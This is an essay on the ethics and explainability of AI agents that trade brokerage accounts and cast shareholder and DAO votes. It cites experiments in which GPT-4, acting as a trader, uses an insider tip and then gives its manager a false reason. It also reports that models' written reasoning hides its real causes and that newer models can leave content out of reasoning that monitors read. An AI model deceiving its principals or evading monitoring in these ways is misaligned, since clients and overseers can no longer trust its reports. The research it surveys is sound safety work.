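# The Ethics of Letting Opaque AI Models Manage Money and Cast Votes Around the Clock

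## What decisions are being handed over, and to what kind of system?

An AI agent is software that takes actions towards a goal someone has set, such as placing an order for shares or casting a vote. It runs on a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules a person wrote. During 2026, several brokerages began letting customers hand real accounts to such agents. JPMorgan's asset-management business, one of the largest in the world, started using an AI platform to help vote its clients' shares. In a few online organisations that hold funds in common, an AI agent is now one of the voters.

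People have long relied on others to look after their money and their votes, so most of the ethical questions are old ones about what a helper owes and who bears the consequences of a mistake. But the helper can now be an AI agent that works through nights and weekends, and nobody, including its developers, can fully explain why it bought one share and not another. The usual term for this is opacity, meaning that people cannot learn, or cannot understand, why a system made a given decision.

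### Delegation and the duties that come with it

Delegation means giving another party the authority to decide or act on behalf of a person or body, called the principal. Someone who goes abroad for a year and asks a sister to let their flat is the principal, and has delegated the choice of tenant to her. The sister needs some freedom, since a traveller who settled every detail in advance would hardly need her, but that freedom also lets her choose a bad tenant or favour her boyfriend.

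Courts and legislatures have dealt with this worry largely through fiduciary duty, which requires someone entrusted with another person's affairs to act with care and in that person's interest. A trustee who looks after $50,000 that a child has inherited would breach the duty of care by putting it all into one company without reading the accounts. Moving the money into a fund that pays the trustee a secret commission would breach the duty of loyalty even if the fund did well, because that duty forbids putting the trustee's or a third party's interests ahead of the child's. In the United States, a broker who merely carries out a customer's orders has lighter duties than an adviser who manages the whole portfolio, and an AI agent that trades inside a broker's app doesn't fit neatly into either role.

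Shareholder votes already passed through several parties before AI was involved. Suppose a teacher pays into a pension fund that owns shares in a carmaker, and the carmaker's annual meeting is to vote on the chief executive's pay. The teacher will not attend and probably doesn't know about the meeting, so the fund's manager votes the shares instead, which is called proxy voting. A large manager holds shares in thousands of companies, so it has commonly paid a proxy adviser, a firm that researches the questions and recommends how to vote. Two such firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the market, according to President Trump's December 2025 executive order on proxy advisers, cited in ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*.

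A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online body whose members normally have one vote for each token they hold. Code on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, carries out their decisions. For example, a DAO of 100 members might vote on whether to spend $1 million of its treasury on new software. If 99 members with 100 tokens each vote no and one member with 10,000 tokens votes yes, the proposal passes by 10,000 to 9,900, and the code releases the money. Members who don't want to read every proposal can assign their voting power to a delegate, who votes with the combined weight of the tokens assigned to them.

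### Three kinds of program

Automated trading is much older than AI agents. In its simplest form, a person writes a rule, such as "sell half my holding if the price falls below $40", and a program carries it out. Even if the rule is foolish, anyone who reads it can tell in advance what the program will do at $39.99 and can explain afterwards exactly why it sold.

A robo-adviser takes over somewhat more. The customer answers a few questions about goals and tolerance for risk, and the service assigns a preset mix of funds, perhaps 60% shares and 40% bonds. When rising share prices push the mix to 70/30, the service sells some shares and buys bonds to restore it. The customer no longer chooses individual investments, but the service can only choose from a short list of options that the provider set in advance.

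An AI agent differs from both because it has to interpret what the customer wants. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives the example of telling an agent to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically. This instruction doesn't specify how large a rise is dramatic or over how many days, whether "exposure" means every share in the account or only the riskier ones, or whether to sell a tenth of them or all of them. The model makes these choices, and a different model might make them differently. Ordinary language is a large part of the appeal of these products, but it also gives the software a good deal of discretion without anyone having decided how much.

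The boundary between the types is blurry because a learned model can help write a fixed rule and then play no part in applying it. When Robinhood (2026) opened its brokerage to agents in May, one of its examples was an agent that tests a strategy against past prices (buy shares that have fallen unusually far, sell when they recover) and then trades with it. Such a product is called an "agent" whether the model leaves the strategy fixed, in which case it could be as readable as any old-fashioned trading program, or keeps revising it every hour.

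### Four degrees of delegation

A system's authority is separate from its sophistication and can be divided into four degrees. A system *informs* when it supplies facts or analysis and a person decides for themselves. It *recommends* when it proposes a particular decision that a person can accept or refuse. It *acts within set limits* when it takes the action itself, within bounds that a person has fixed, such as a sum of money or a list of permitted investments. It *acts with no one watching* when no person is monitoring its individual actions at or near the time it takes them. Limits may still apply in that last case, since a cap on an account holds while its owner is asleep.

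On this scale, a system that prepares an order and waits for the customer to press "approve" is recommending, whatever its maker calls it. If the customer turns off the approval step, the system is acting, even though its model and instruction haven't changed.

The lower degrees of delegation can also do harm. Public, an American brokerage app, found that almost half of customers' conversations with its AI research assistant were followed by a transaction within 24 hours, according to Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025). The assistant only provided information, and the figure doesn't show that it caused all those trades, since there is no comparison group and people who look up a company on a brokerage app are often about to trade anyway. Still, a tool that people use so close to the moment of decision has plenty of room to influence it. Similarly, when a system only makes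 recommendations but a person accepts every one, the formal power to refuse has little effect.

### The retail brokers

Public went further early on, with Agents that monitor the market and trade on instructions the customer has written. *Public Introduces AI Agents for Automated Portfolio Management* (Dharap, 2026) reports that the rollout began on 31 March 2026. At launch only selected members could use the Agents, and Public promised them a detailed log of everything an agent did in the account. These agents act within set limits. *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* (Miczulski) notes that the customer has to approve an agent before it goes live, and that it then works from the standing instruction.

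Robinhood followed on 27 May with a different design. Customers connected an agent from elsewhere through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI applications to outside tools and data. Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported that the agent could reach only the money the customer had put into a separate account. At first it could trade only shares; options came soon after, and on 1 July the company confirmed that cryptocurrency would be next. Robinhood warned in its launch disclosures that an agent might place orders without the customer's direct input on each one. This agent too acts within set limits, but no one is watching it when the customer stops looking at the notifications.

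Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, launched Coinbase for Agents on 11 June. It is a separate account through which an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT can trade cryptocurrency and pay for services once the user has set spending limits, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). Users give instructions in everyday language, and these can be as broad as managing their money or rebalancing a portfolio, according to The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* (2026). SoFi's Composer, which launched in late June after SoFi bought Composer Securities, may be an older kind of system. According to Miczulski, it runs on rules that the customer sets and can test against past data before switching them on. That leaves much less for a learned model to decide once trading starts.

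More firms joined in the second half of the year. In August the Munich firm Scalable Capital, which has more than a million customers, let clients link ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to their accounts to analyse holdings and execute trades (Faridi, 2026, *Scalable Capital To Allow AI Agents To Manage Investment Portfolios*). On 21 October Interactive Brokers (2026) announced Autonomous Trading, which lets eligible clients authorise a connected AI to monitor more than 75,000 listed stocks, options and funds and submit trades on criteria the client defines. No human could follow that many securities, so the client relies on the AI for monitoring as well as judgement. Charles Schwab has been more cautious. Its October pilot connects a single AI model and bars it from moving client funds (EconoTimes, 2026, *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*), though that bar does not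 by itself prevent the model from placing orders.

Robinhood's second launch had the widest potential reach. On 29 September the company announced Robinhood Agents, which sit inside its app and need no technical setup. The user names an agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and can then type a simple request, such as an order for $200 of Ford stock. Roberts (2026) wrote in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but in its own announcement Robinhood (2026) said only that the product was "coming soon" to eligible US customers. By 27 October the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, was telling investors that customers could now trade through agents directly in the app, though he called the in-app features early, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

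In this version the system recommends trades and the customer approves each one by default, but the customer can turn off the approval step at any time and let the system trade on its own. Robinhood also announced Loops, standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, including an overnight strategy that looks for opportunities while the customer sleeps. With approval switched off, the agent could trade with no one watching, which is presented as a selling point. As of late September, Loops had not been released either.

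Robinhood has released the most figures on how many people use these systems. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using the firm's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described those uses as agents "transacting", which is hard to believe because it would mean about 200 transactions a day for every account ever opened, including idle ones. A tool use can be just a request for a price, and most of them probably are. The money gives a better sense of scale. On the October call, Tenev put the assets in agentic accounts at more than $250 million, while the platform as a whole held close to $400 billion, as 金融界 reported. Agents therefore had access to about six cents of every hundred dollars at Robinhood, and the average agentic account held about $1,700. Tenev also said that adoption was accelerating. These figures don't show how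 many customers have turned off the approval step, so we can't tell from them whether most of these agents recommend or act.

### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

The share votes involve far more money. In January 2026, news emerged that JPMorgan's asset-management business, which manages over $4.5 trillion, would replace outside proxy advisers with an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, for votes at US companies. ESG Today, which saw the company's memo, reported that the platform would cover all aspects of the US voting process and analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. In the memo, JPMorgan described itself as the first major investment firm to drop external advisers for US votes.

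The phrase "all aspects" suggests that the system itself votes. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, a memorandum by Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues at the law firm Wachtell Lipton, gives a narrower account. It cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the bank would use Proxy IQ to manage voting and give recommendations to portfolio managers, taking over the usual role of ISS and Glass Lewis. On that description, a human still makes the decision after Proxy IQ gives a recommendation.

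Neither account shows how much the humans decide. If each of 3,000 meetings had only five questions on the ballot, the portfolio managers would face 15,000 votes a year on top of running their portfolios. They may study the contested questions and approve the rest with little scrutiny, or they may often overrule the platform; the public record doesn't show how often they disagree with it. The learned model's contribution is also unclear. It might assess a pay proposal itself, or it might only gather the facts to which JPMorgan's written voting policy then applies. The phrase "AI-powered" fits both, though the second delegates far less. Braswell and colleagues say investors are only beginning to use AI in proxy voting and expect more of them to build their own models.

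### AI delegates in DAOs

Some DAOs have formally handed over more, though the evidence is much thinner. DeGov, a company that makes governance software, runs an AI delegate called the DeGov Agent. According to DeGov's *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, the agent analyses blockchain and other data, votes automatically before each deadline, and publishes reasons that draw on the proposal, members' comments and poll sentiment. DeGov says the agent is live at ENS, the DAO behind a naming system for blockchain addresses, and Lazy Summer Protocol, a decentralised-finance project. If the description is right, the agent is at the far end of the scale, acting with no one watching, at least in routine operation.

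That description, however, comes from a sales pitch that DeGov posted on the forum of another blockchain community, IOTA, to ask whether IOTA would like an AI delegate too. Much of the public information about AI delegates also comes from vendors trying to sell them. A listed delegate may have little influence, because under token-weighted voting a delegate has no weight unless someone assigns tokens to it, and DeGov does not report how many tokens its agent has been assigned.

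Outsiders can check part of this, which they cannot do with Proxy IQ. DeGov published the agent's blockchain address, so anyone can count the votes and delegations recorded on the public ledger. But they cannot tell from the ledger whether someone at DeGov read the model's decision before the vote was submitted.

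## Why can nobody say exactly why the system made a trade or cast a vote?

If an AI agent sells half of a customer's shares in a retailer overnight, the customer can ask it why and get a reason within seconds, but that reason may be plausible without being true. A faithful explanation states what actually produced the decision, and researchers don't yet have a method that reliably delivers one for a large learned model. Some of what the customer can't find out, however, is information that a company has but hasn't published.

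### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring to secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the scale and form of learned models.

Disclosure would fix the part of the problem that is due to secrecy. JPMorgan could publish how often its portfolio managers reject Proxy IQ's recommendations without any advance in computer science. The companies that supply the models also withhold information. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of the text in which its models work through a problem, and some of Anthropic's models omit that text by default. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of how far outsiders can rely on such text, and finds that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind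 publishes all four.

Lack of expertise is harder to fix. A DAO can publish all its code, but most of its members still won't be able to read it. Publishing it helps them only if someone competent reads the code for them.

The size and structure of these models also prevent experts from explaining their decisions. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, but even a small model has about three billion of them. Reading one per second would take most of a century and reveal very little, because no single weight stands for anything like "sell after bad earnings". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model (the kind of learned model behind ChatGPT and Claude) runs many computations in parallel and uses the same components to represent many different things. An engineer with the weights could list every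 multiplication behind a sell order and still be unable to tell the customer whether the retailer's debts influenced it.

Published weights let outsiders run experiments that they otherwise couldn't. But even if a firm is right that nobody fully understands its model, that doesn't excuse withholding a simple count of overruled recommendations.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

One approach leaves the inside of the model alone and divides the credit for its output among its inputs, or features. The usual method, feature attribution by Shapley values, borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a team whose members contribute unequally:

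$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the full set of *n* features, *S* is any group of features without feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The term in square brackets is the amount *i* adds to the output when it joins the group. The fraction in front weights the groups so that φ is the average amount *i* adds over every order in which the features could be added.

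With two features, the calculation is short. Suppose the agent places a sell order with a probability of 0.2 in ordinary conditions, 0.5 if the retailer has missed its earnings forecast, 0.3 if prices are falling, and 0.9 if both are true. Adding the earnings miss first raises the probability by 0.3 (from 0.2 to 0.5), and adding it second raises it by 0.6 (from 0.3 to 0.9), for an average of 0.45. Falling prices raise it by 0.1 if added first and 0.4 if added second, for an average of 0.25. The two attributions add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

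So the earnings miss mattered nearly twice as much as the prices, which sounds like an answer. But compare a second, invented model:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selling with neither feature | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| With the earnings miss only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| With falling prices only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| With both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attribution to the earnings miss | 0.45 | 0.45 |
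| Attribution to falling prices | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two different models produce identical attributions. In the second model, each feature adds the same amount regardless of the other. In the first, the features acting alone account for only 0.4 of the rise, and the other 0.3 appears only when they occur together. The formula splits that 0.3 evenly between them, so the customer can't tell from the result that the features interacted. Someone who used the attributions to predict what the agent would do if the next earnings miss came in a calm market could be very wrong.

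Deciding what "neither" means also takes some judgement. A company always has some earnings figure, so whoever computes the attribution has to substitute a typical one, and a different idea of typical gives different numbers. Twenty features form just over a million groups, which is too many to run in practice, so people test a sample. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used this method to explain language models' predictions about loans and bankruptcies, and reported about 440 runs of the model for one case with 21 features. Those data were in tidy tables, but if an agent has just read forty pages of company filings, somebody must first decide whether a "feature" is a word, a paragraph or a whole document.

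*Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by treating each agent as a feature. It describes a team of language-model agents that choose a portfolio together, and uses Shapley values to divide credit for the holdings among them. An investor could learn that one agent was mostly responsible for a large position in bonds, but not why that agent favoured them.

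### Finding what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. The retailer had missed its forecast and prices were falling, so the chance of a sell order was 0.9. It would have been 0.3 if the retailer had met its forecast while prices fell, and 0.5 if the retailer had missed its forecast while prices held steady. Most people will find this easier to use than a pair of attributions because they learn what to watch for next time.

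However, both statements are true, so a broker that doesn't want to discuss how its agent reacts to earnings news can mention only the prices. Neither statement establishes what would have happened that night, because an agent with a 0.3 chance of selling might still have sold.

A bigger difficulty is that people only test the changes they think of. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Gemma, a Google language model, kept misdescribing a short piece of code that picks a random number. Renaming the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" didn't change the arithmetic, but it reduced the error from 26 of 30 runs to 1 of 30. Names can matter in finance too. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 judged news headlines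 with and without the company's name. The trades earned more without the name, because the model's general knowledge of the company was a distraction. A customer asking about a bad trade would be unlikely to ask what the agent would have done if the company had a different name.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity, which might reveal causes nobody suspects. None of the tools improved the predictor's forecasts of which edits would change the model's behaviour, although the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests to find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted. The experiments themselves cost roughly $1 to $2 per investigation. A broker could easily afford that for a disputed trade, but a customer usually has neither the full inputs nor the means to rerun the model on them.

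### The model's own account

The customer will normally see a paragraph that the agent wrote. Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps often improve the answer, and they read like a record of deliberation.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reports how it reached its answer. Researchers slipped a hint about the answer into an exam question, picked out the cases where the model had used the hint, and checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Those models are old now, and results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 openly available models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%,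 and training method mattered more than model size. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal activity found that it combined a rough match to similar sums with some more exact addition. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. Because that method is a valid way to add, nobody could have caught the mismatch by reading the explanation.

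AlMarri and colleagues looked for the same gap in financial data. They had four small language models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and lapsed licences, and asked each model whether a given feature would push the prediction up, down or neither way. When the models also had to give a short reason, their answers matched the Shapley values for between 29% and 57% of features on average, compared with 33% for guessing. The test was slightly unfair because the question asked about a feature's effect on the task in general, so a model could have answered correctly about bankruptcy while basing its own predictions on something else. A customer who took the answer as an account of the model's decision would be misled just the same.

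A system may give a false reason for a trade when the true one is inconvenient. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and received an insider tip. In most runs it traded on the tip, and it usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

Requiring a model to explain every trade may also change its trades somewhat. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested language models on risky choices, with and without a request for reasons. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices closer to those of a textbook rational decision-maker, but asking for a full mathematical rationale often gave worse results than asking for the single sentence.

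Written reasoning can be useful even if it isn't faithful, because a supervisor may spot signs of misconduct in it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the actions. But several of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than anticipated. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down any working, and they are better at leaving out specified content when told to, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), though AISI gave no figure for how often that happens in ordinary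 use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also forecasts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It measures how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well the model can control what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies.

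The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards models for reasoning that is informative about their output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and it helped with all three. Reasoning that helps someone predict a sale could still leave out part of what caused it, so the customer with the missing shares would be only somewhat better off.

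### Why a log doesn't settle it

The log that Public promised its customers might record that an agent read two news articles at 2.14 a.m. and sold 300 shares a minute later. It wouldn't show which article led to the sale, or whether either did.

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. A false headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA reaches an agent on day 1, and the agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares on day 3 and again on day 5, and by day 9 the position has lost money. A record of orders shows two authorised purchases and no sign of a problem. A fuller record would include the headline and the stored belief, but a reviewer would still need to rerun the day 5 decision without the headline to find out whether the headline affected it. Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision: the time-stamped inputs,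 the reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the exact model and settings, and any human intervention. None of the studies they surveyed recorded all five.

Rerunning the decision isn't straightforward either, because the same prompt may not produce the same result. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among them partly at random. Even if the operator switches the randomness off, the output may still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers group customers' requests. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, which changes the order of the arithmetic. Because computers round numbers as they go, adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total, and this sometimes changes which word the model picks. msuiche's *The hidden math bug that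 makes AI unpredictable* reports that 1,000 identical requests in the company's test produced 80 different outputs, which all began with the same 102 word fragments and then diverged. Thinking Machines released code that removes this source of variation, but a customer can't make a broker's supplier use it.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how consistently AI agents repeated their decisions and steps on invented back-office tasks. One agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4 with its usual randomness left on, handled 50 faulty data records three times each. It reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the records, but used its tools in the same sequence on only 26%. It chose to quarantine one record, which contained a negative share price, in all three runs, but called for a human only in the first. Some other agents took identical steps but reached different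 decisions.

A rerun that matches the original is also weaker evidence than it looks. Khatchadourian calculates that if an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all match 73% of the time, and eight runs will all match only 43% of the time.

### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In a 2019 paper, she argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes (models whose workings nobody can follow) and use readable models instead, such as a short list of rules or a points system that a loan officer could add up by hand.

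Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box is a second, simpler account of what the model does. If the account matched the model in every case, people could use it instead of the model, so it must be wrong somewhere. An account that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one customer in ten, and that customer can't tell. Rudin also argues that a model can be accurate without being opaque, at least when the data come as a table of meaningful columns such as income and missed payments. Her team entered a readable model for home-equity loans in a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, and it was about as accurate as the black boxes.

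Later finance studies rarely compare a readable learned model directly with a language model, but their results don't suggest that opacity improves predictions much on tabular data. AlMarri and colleagues tested whether four small language models, with no training for the task, could tell cases that had a given outcome, such as bankruptcy, from cases that did not. Given one of each, the models ranked the pair correctly between 53% and 64% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models, or ones trained for the task, would presumably do better.

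Simple trading rules have been surprisingly hard for language models to beat. Ren and colleagues report that on the PortBench benchmark, 90% of the combinations of model and risk profile failed to beat an equal split of the money across the available investments in 2024. Another study in their survey extended the test of language-model strategies to 20 years and more than 100 stocks, and most of the advantage reported in earlier papers disappeared. On another benchmark, StockBench, most models failed to beat buying and holding in the first version, but most succeeded in the revised version, over a period when holding returned 0.4%. Models have also improved quickly, so these results are not a safe guide to the agents that brokers offer now.

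Rudin's case is weaker when the input is language. A points system can't interpret a customer's instruction to cut back "if things get rough", or a forty-page argument over a chief executive's pay. Researchers have tried to make language models easier to understand, for example by forcing most of their weights to zero, but Barez and colleagues note that these models perform worse than ordinary ones unless they are far larger, which is currently impractical.

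One compromise is to have the language model propose a rule that then determines the trades. Some research systems already write their trading signals as formulas, which Ren and colleagues consider easier to review than free-text decisions because people can inspect a formula and test it on past prices. Why the model came up with that formula remains obscure, but that matters much less once someone has checked what the formula does. Votes could work similarly. A model might extract from the company's documents that the chief executive's pay rose 40% while the shares fell, and a written policy would then determine the vote. Anyone with the documents could check the 40% figure.

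### Are human fund managers any clearer?

In the discussion around the LessWrong forum post *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful*, one natural reply is that people's stated reasons are often rationalisations too. If clients accept that from a fund manager, it seems odd to demand more of software.

The reply is right about people. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and when asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position. Language models have done nearly the same thing. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the answer in that position on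 new questions, but never gave its position as a reason.

But clients have never depended on a manager's self-knowledge. The duty of loyalty forbids secret commissions, so no one has to establish whether a commission swayed the manager. Investigators can read the manager's messages and question colleagues separately, and they have a fair idea of what to look for because they are familiar with greed and panic. Some of these protections also work for AI agents. A ban on conflicts of interest applies whoever or whatever makes the decision, and a record of the agent's inputs would show the insider tip in the GPT-4 experiment, whatever reason the agent gave. But familiarity with human motives doesn't help investigators find the causes of an AI agent's errors. Someone who knows people well would never guess that the names "max" and "min" caused an error. The comparison with human managers is therefore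 a good reason not to demand perfect self-knowledge from software, but it gives little reason to believe what the software writes about itself.

An AI agent could be easier to examine than a human fund manager in one respect. A firm that has kept the inputs and the exact model can remove one headline, rerun the agent's decision thirty times, and count how often it sells, which is impossible with a person. But Ren and colleagues found that few studies of trading agents keep records of such reruns, and suppliers update their models, so the version that made the trade may be gone by the time anyone asks about it.

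## What explanation is owed to the people affected?

People affected by the same decision need an explanation for different purposes. The client, whose money or vote the system uses, has to decide whether to keep using the system and whether to complain. A third party, such as a borrower rejected by a lender's model or a token holder outvoted by an AI delegate, did not choose the system but has to live with the result. A supervisor, such as a financial regulator or a firm's own auditor, has to check whether the system works properly across thousands of cases.

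Suppose a trading agent sells a client's shares overnight, and the client loses out on $400 when the price recovers by lunchtime. The client wants to know whether the agent followed the instruction and whether it is likely to do the same again. The buyer is no more entitled to the agent's reasons than to a human seller's. The supervisor may not care about this sale unless the agent made the same mistake in 5,000 other accounts.

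The client's claim to an explanation is the easiest to justify, because the client delegated the decisions. Someone who lets a flat for an owner living abroad has to tell the owner what they did with the rent and why they chose the tenant. Third parties have not delegated anything, so their claim needs another basis.

### Vredenburgh's argument

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes how Washington, D.C., introduced a model for scoring its teachers in 2009 and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

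Vredenburgh thinks such treatment is wrong because it deprives people of what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to stand up for their interests within an institution. This involves having some say in the rules, planning around them, and getting mistakes corrected. Suppose a lender counts missed phone bills against applicants. A borrower who doesn't know this can't argue that the rule is unfair, won't know to prioritize phone bills, and can't point out that a missed bill belonged to the previous tenant.

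This interest supports a right only if it is weighty, widespread and under threat, and if explanations protect it better than the alternatives would without imposing too great a burden. One less burdensome alternative is to give people the facts without the reasons. Vredenburgh responds with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a string of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal regulator. An applicant without a lawyer in the family would probably not have seen the significance of a "red" score. To contest the result, most people would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

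Vredenburgh has a fairly general explanation in mind. Decision-makers should state the main rules and the reasons for them, and tell people what usually leads to a better result. People should also have free access to an expert who can help them use this information, as a caseworker helps someone through the welfare system.

General information about how a system works can be enough to help people challenge its mistakes. The Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that treated people's yearly income as if they had earned it evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 picking fruit for six months and claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights with no work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge a mistaken debt without knowing more about how the algorithm had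 handled their own file.

That algorithm followed a simple formula, though. For complex models, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that produce a simpler imitation of the model, and she considers such explanations "both possible and cheap". This now looks optimistic for large language models, since nobody can reliably tell whether a simple account of a decision is faithful. Her fallback is that when the stakes are high and a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, the institution may not use an opaque procedure that leaves them unable to learn how to satisfy the rules.

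Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid. It therefore applies well to the refused borrower, since many people can't buy a home or a car without credit. It hardly applies to a Robinhood customer, who can close an agentic account at any time. The teacher whose pension fund votes her shares is somewhere in between, because her employer may have chosen the fund and she would lose a lot by leaving the scheme. A DAO member can usually sell their tokens and leave, so an outvoted member has only a weak claim to an explanation under this argument.

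### Do people expect too much of machines?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) also supports some right to explanation, but argues against demanding fuller explanations from machines than from people. A judge or loan officer explains a decision with a few sentences of reasons, and nobody asks what happened in their brain, even though the person's appearance may have swayed them. The paper quotes a researcher who says that human credit checkers are more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one.

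Zerilli and colleagues base their standard on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night because she is saving for a house and overspent last week, saying so explains her choice better than an account of her neurons would. An explanation of an algorithm should likewise pick out the few factors that mattered. They criticise a House of Lords committee that wanted, in a 2018 report, to keep AI out of decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a full explanation. They fear that such a rule would exclude accurate systems from medicine and finance while people there kept deciding by hunch.

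Some evidence suggests that people do apply a double standard. In three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that seeing a model's three billion weights would not help a refused borrower. But they accept her claim to ordinary reasons, and their argument doesn't weaken it. Treating a model's reasons like Mary's is a problem, though. Mary's explanation is useful partly because it helps a friend predict that she will stay in next Saturday too, and an unfaithful explanation from an agent doesn't help a client predict what the agent will do.

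The argument is weakest against the supervisor, who can use technical detail that wouldn't help a borrower. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, holds that concern about opaque AI is not mistaken even if such AI is at least as transparent as people are. One reason to agree is that a model's errors can affect many more people. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants he or she handles, while a faulty model can harm everyone who applies to the bank, so it makes sense for a supervisor to examine the model more closely.

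### When proven accuracy matters more

The philosopher Alex John London uses examples from medicine to argue that people can reasonably trust a decision nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it helps. A convincing but false explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong.

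London concludes that when knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that people should use a system only for the task on which they have tested it. One of his examples is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Critics treated this as evidence that doctors must be able to understand such models. London points out that the prediction was correct for patients who received normal care, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. The mistake would be to use the model to decide who needed intensive care.

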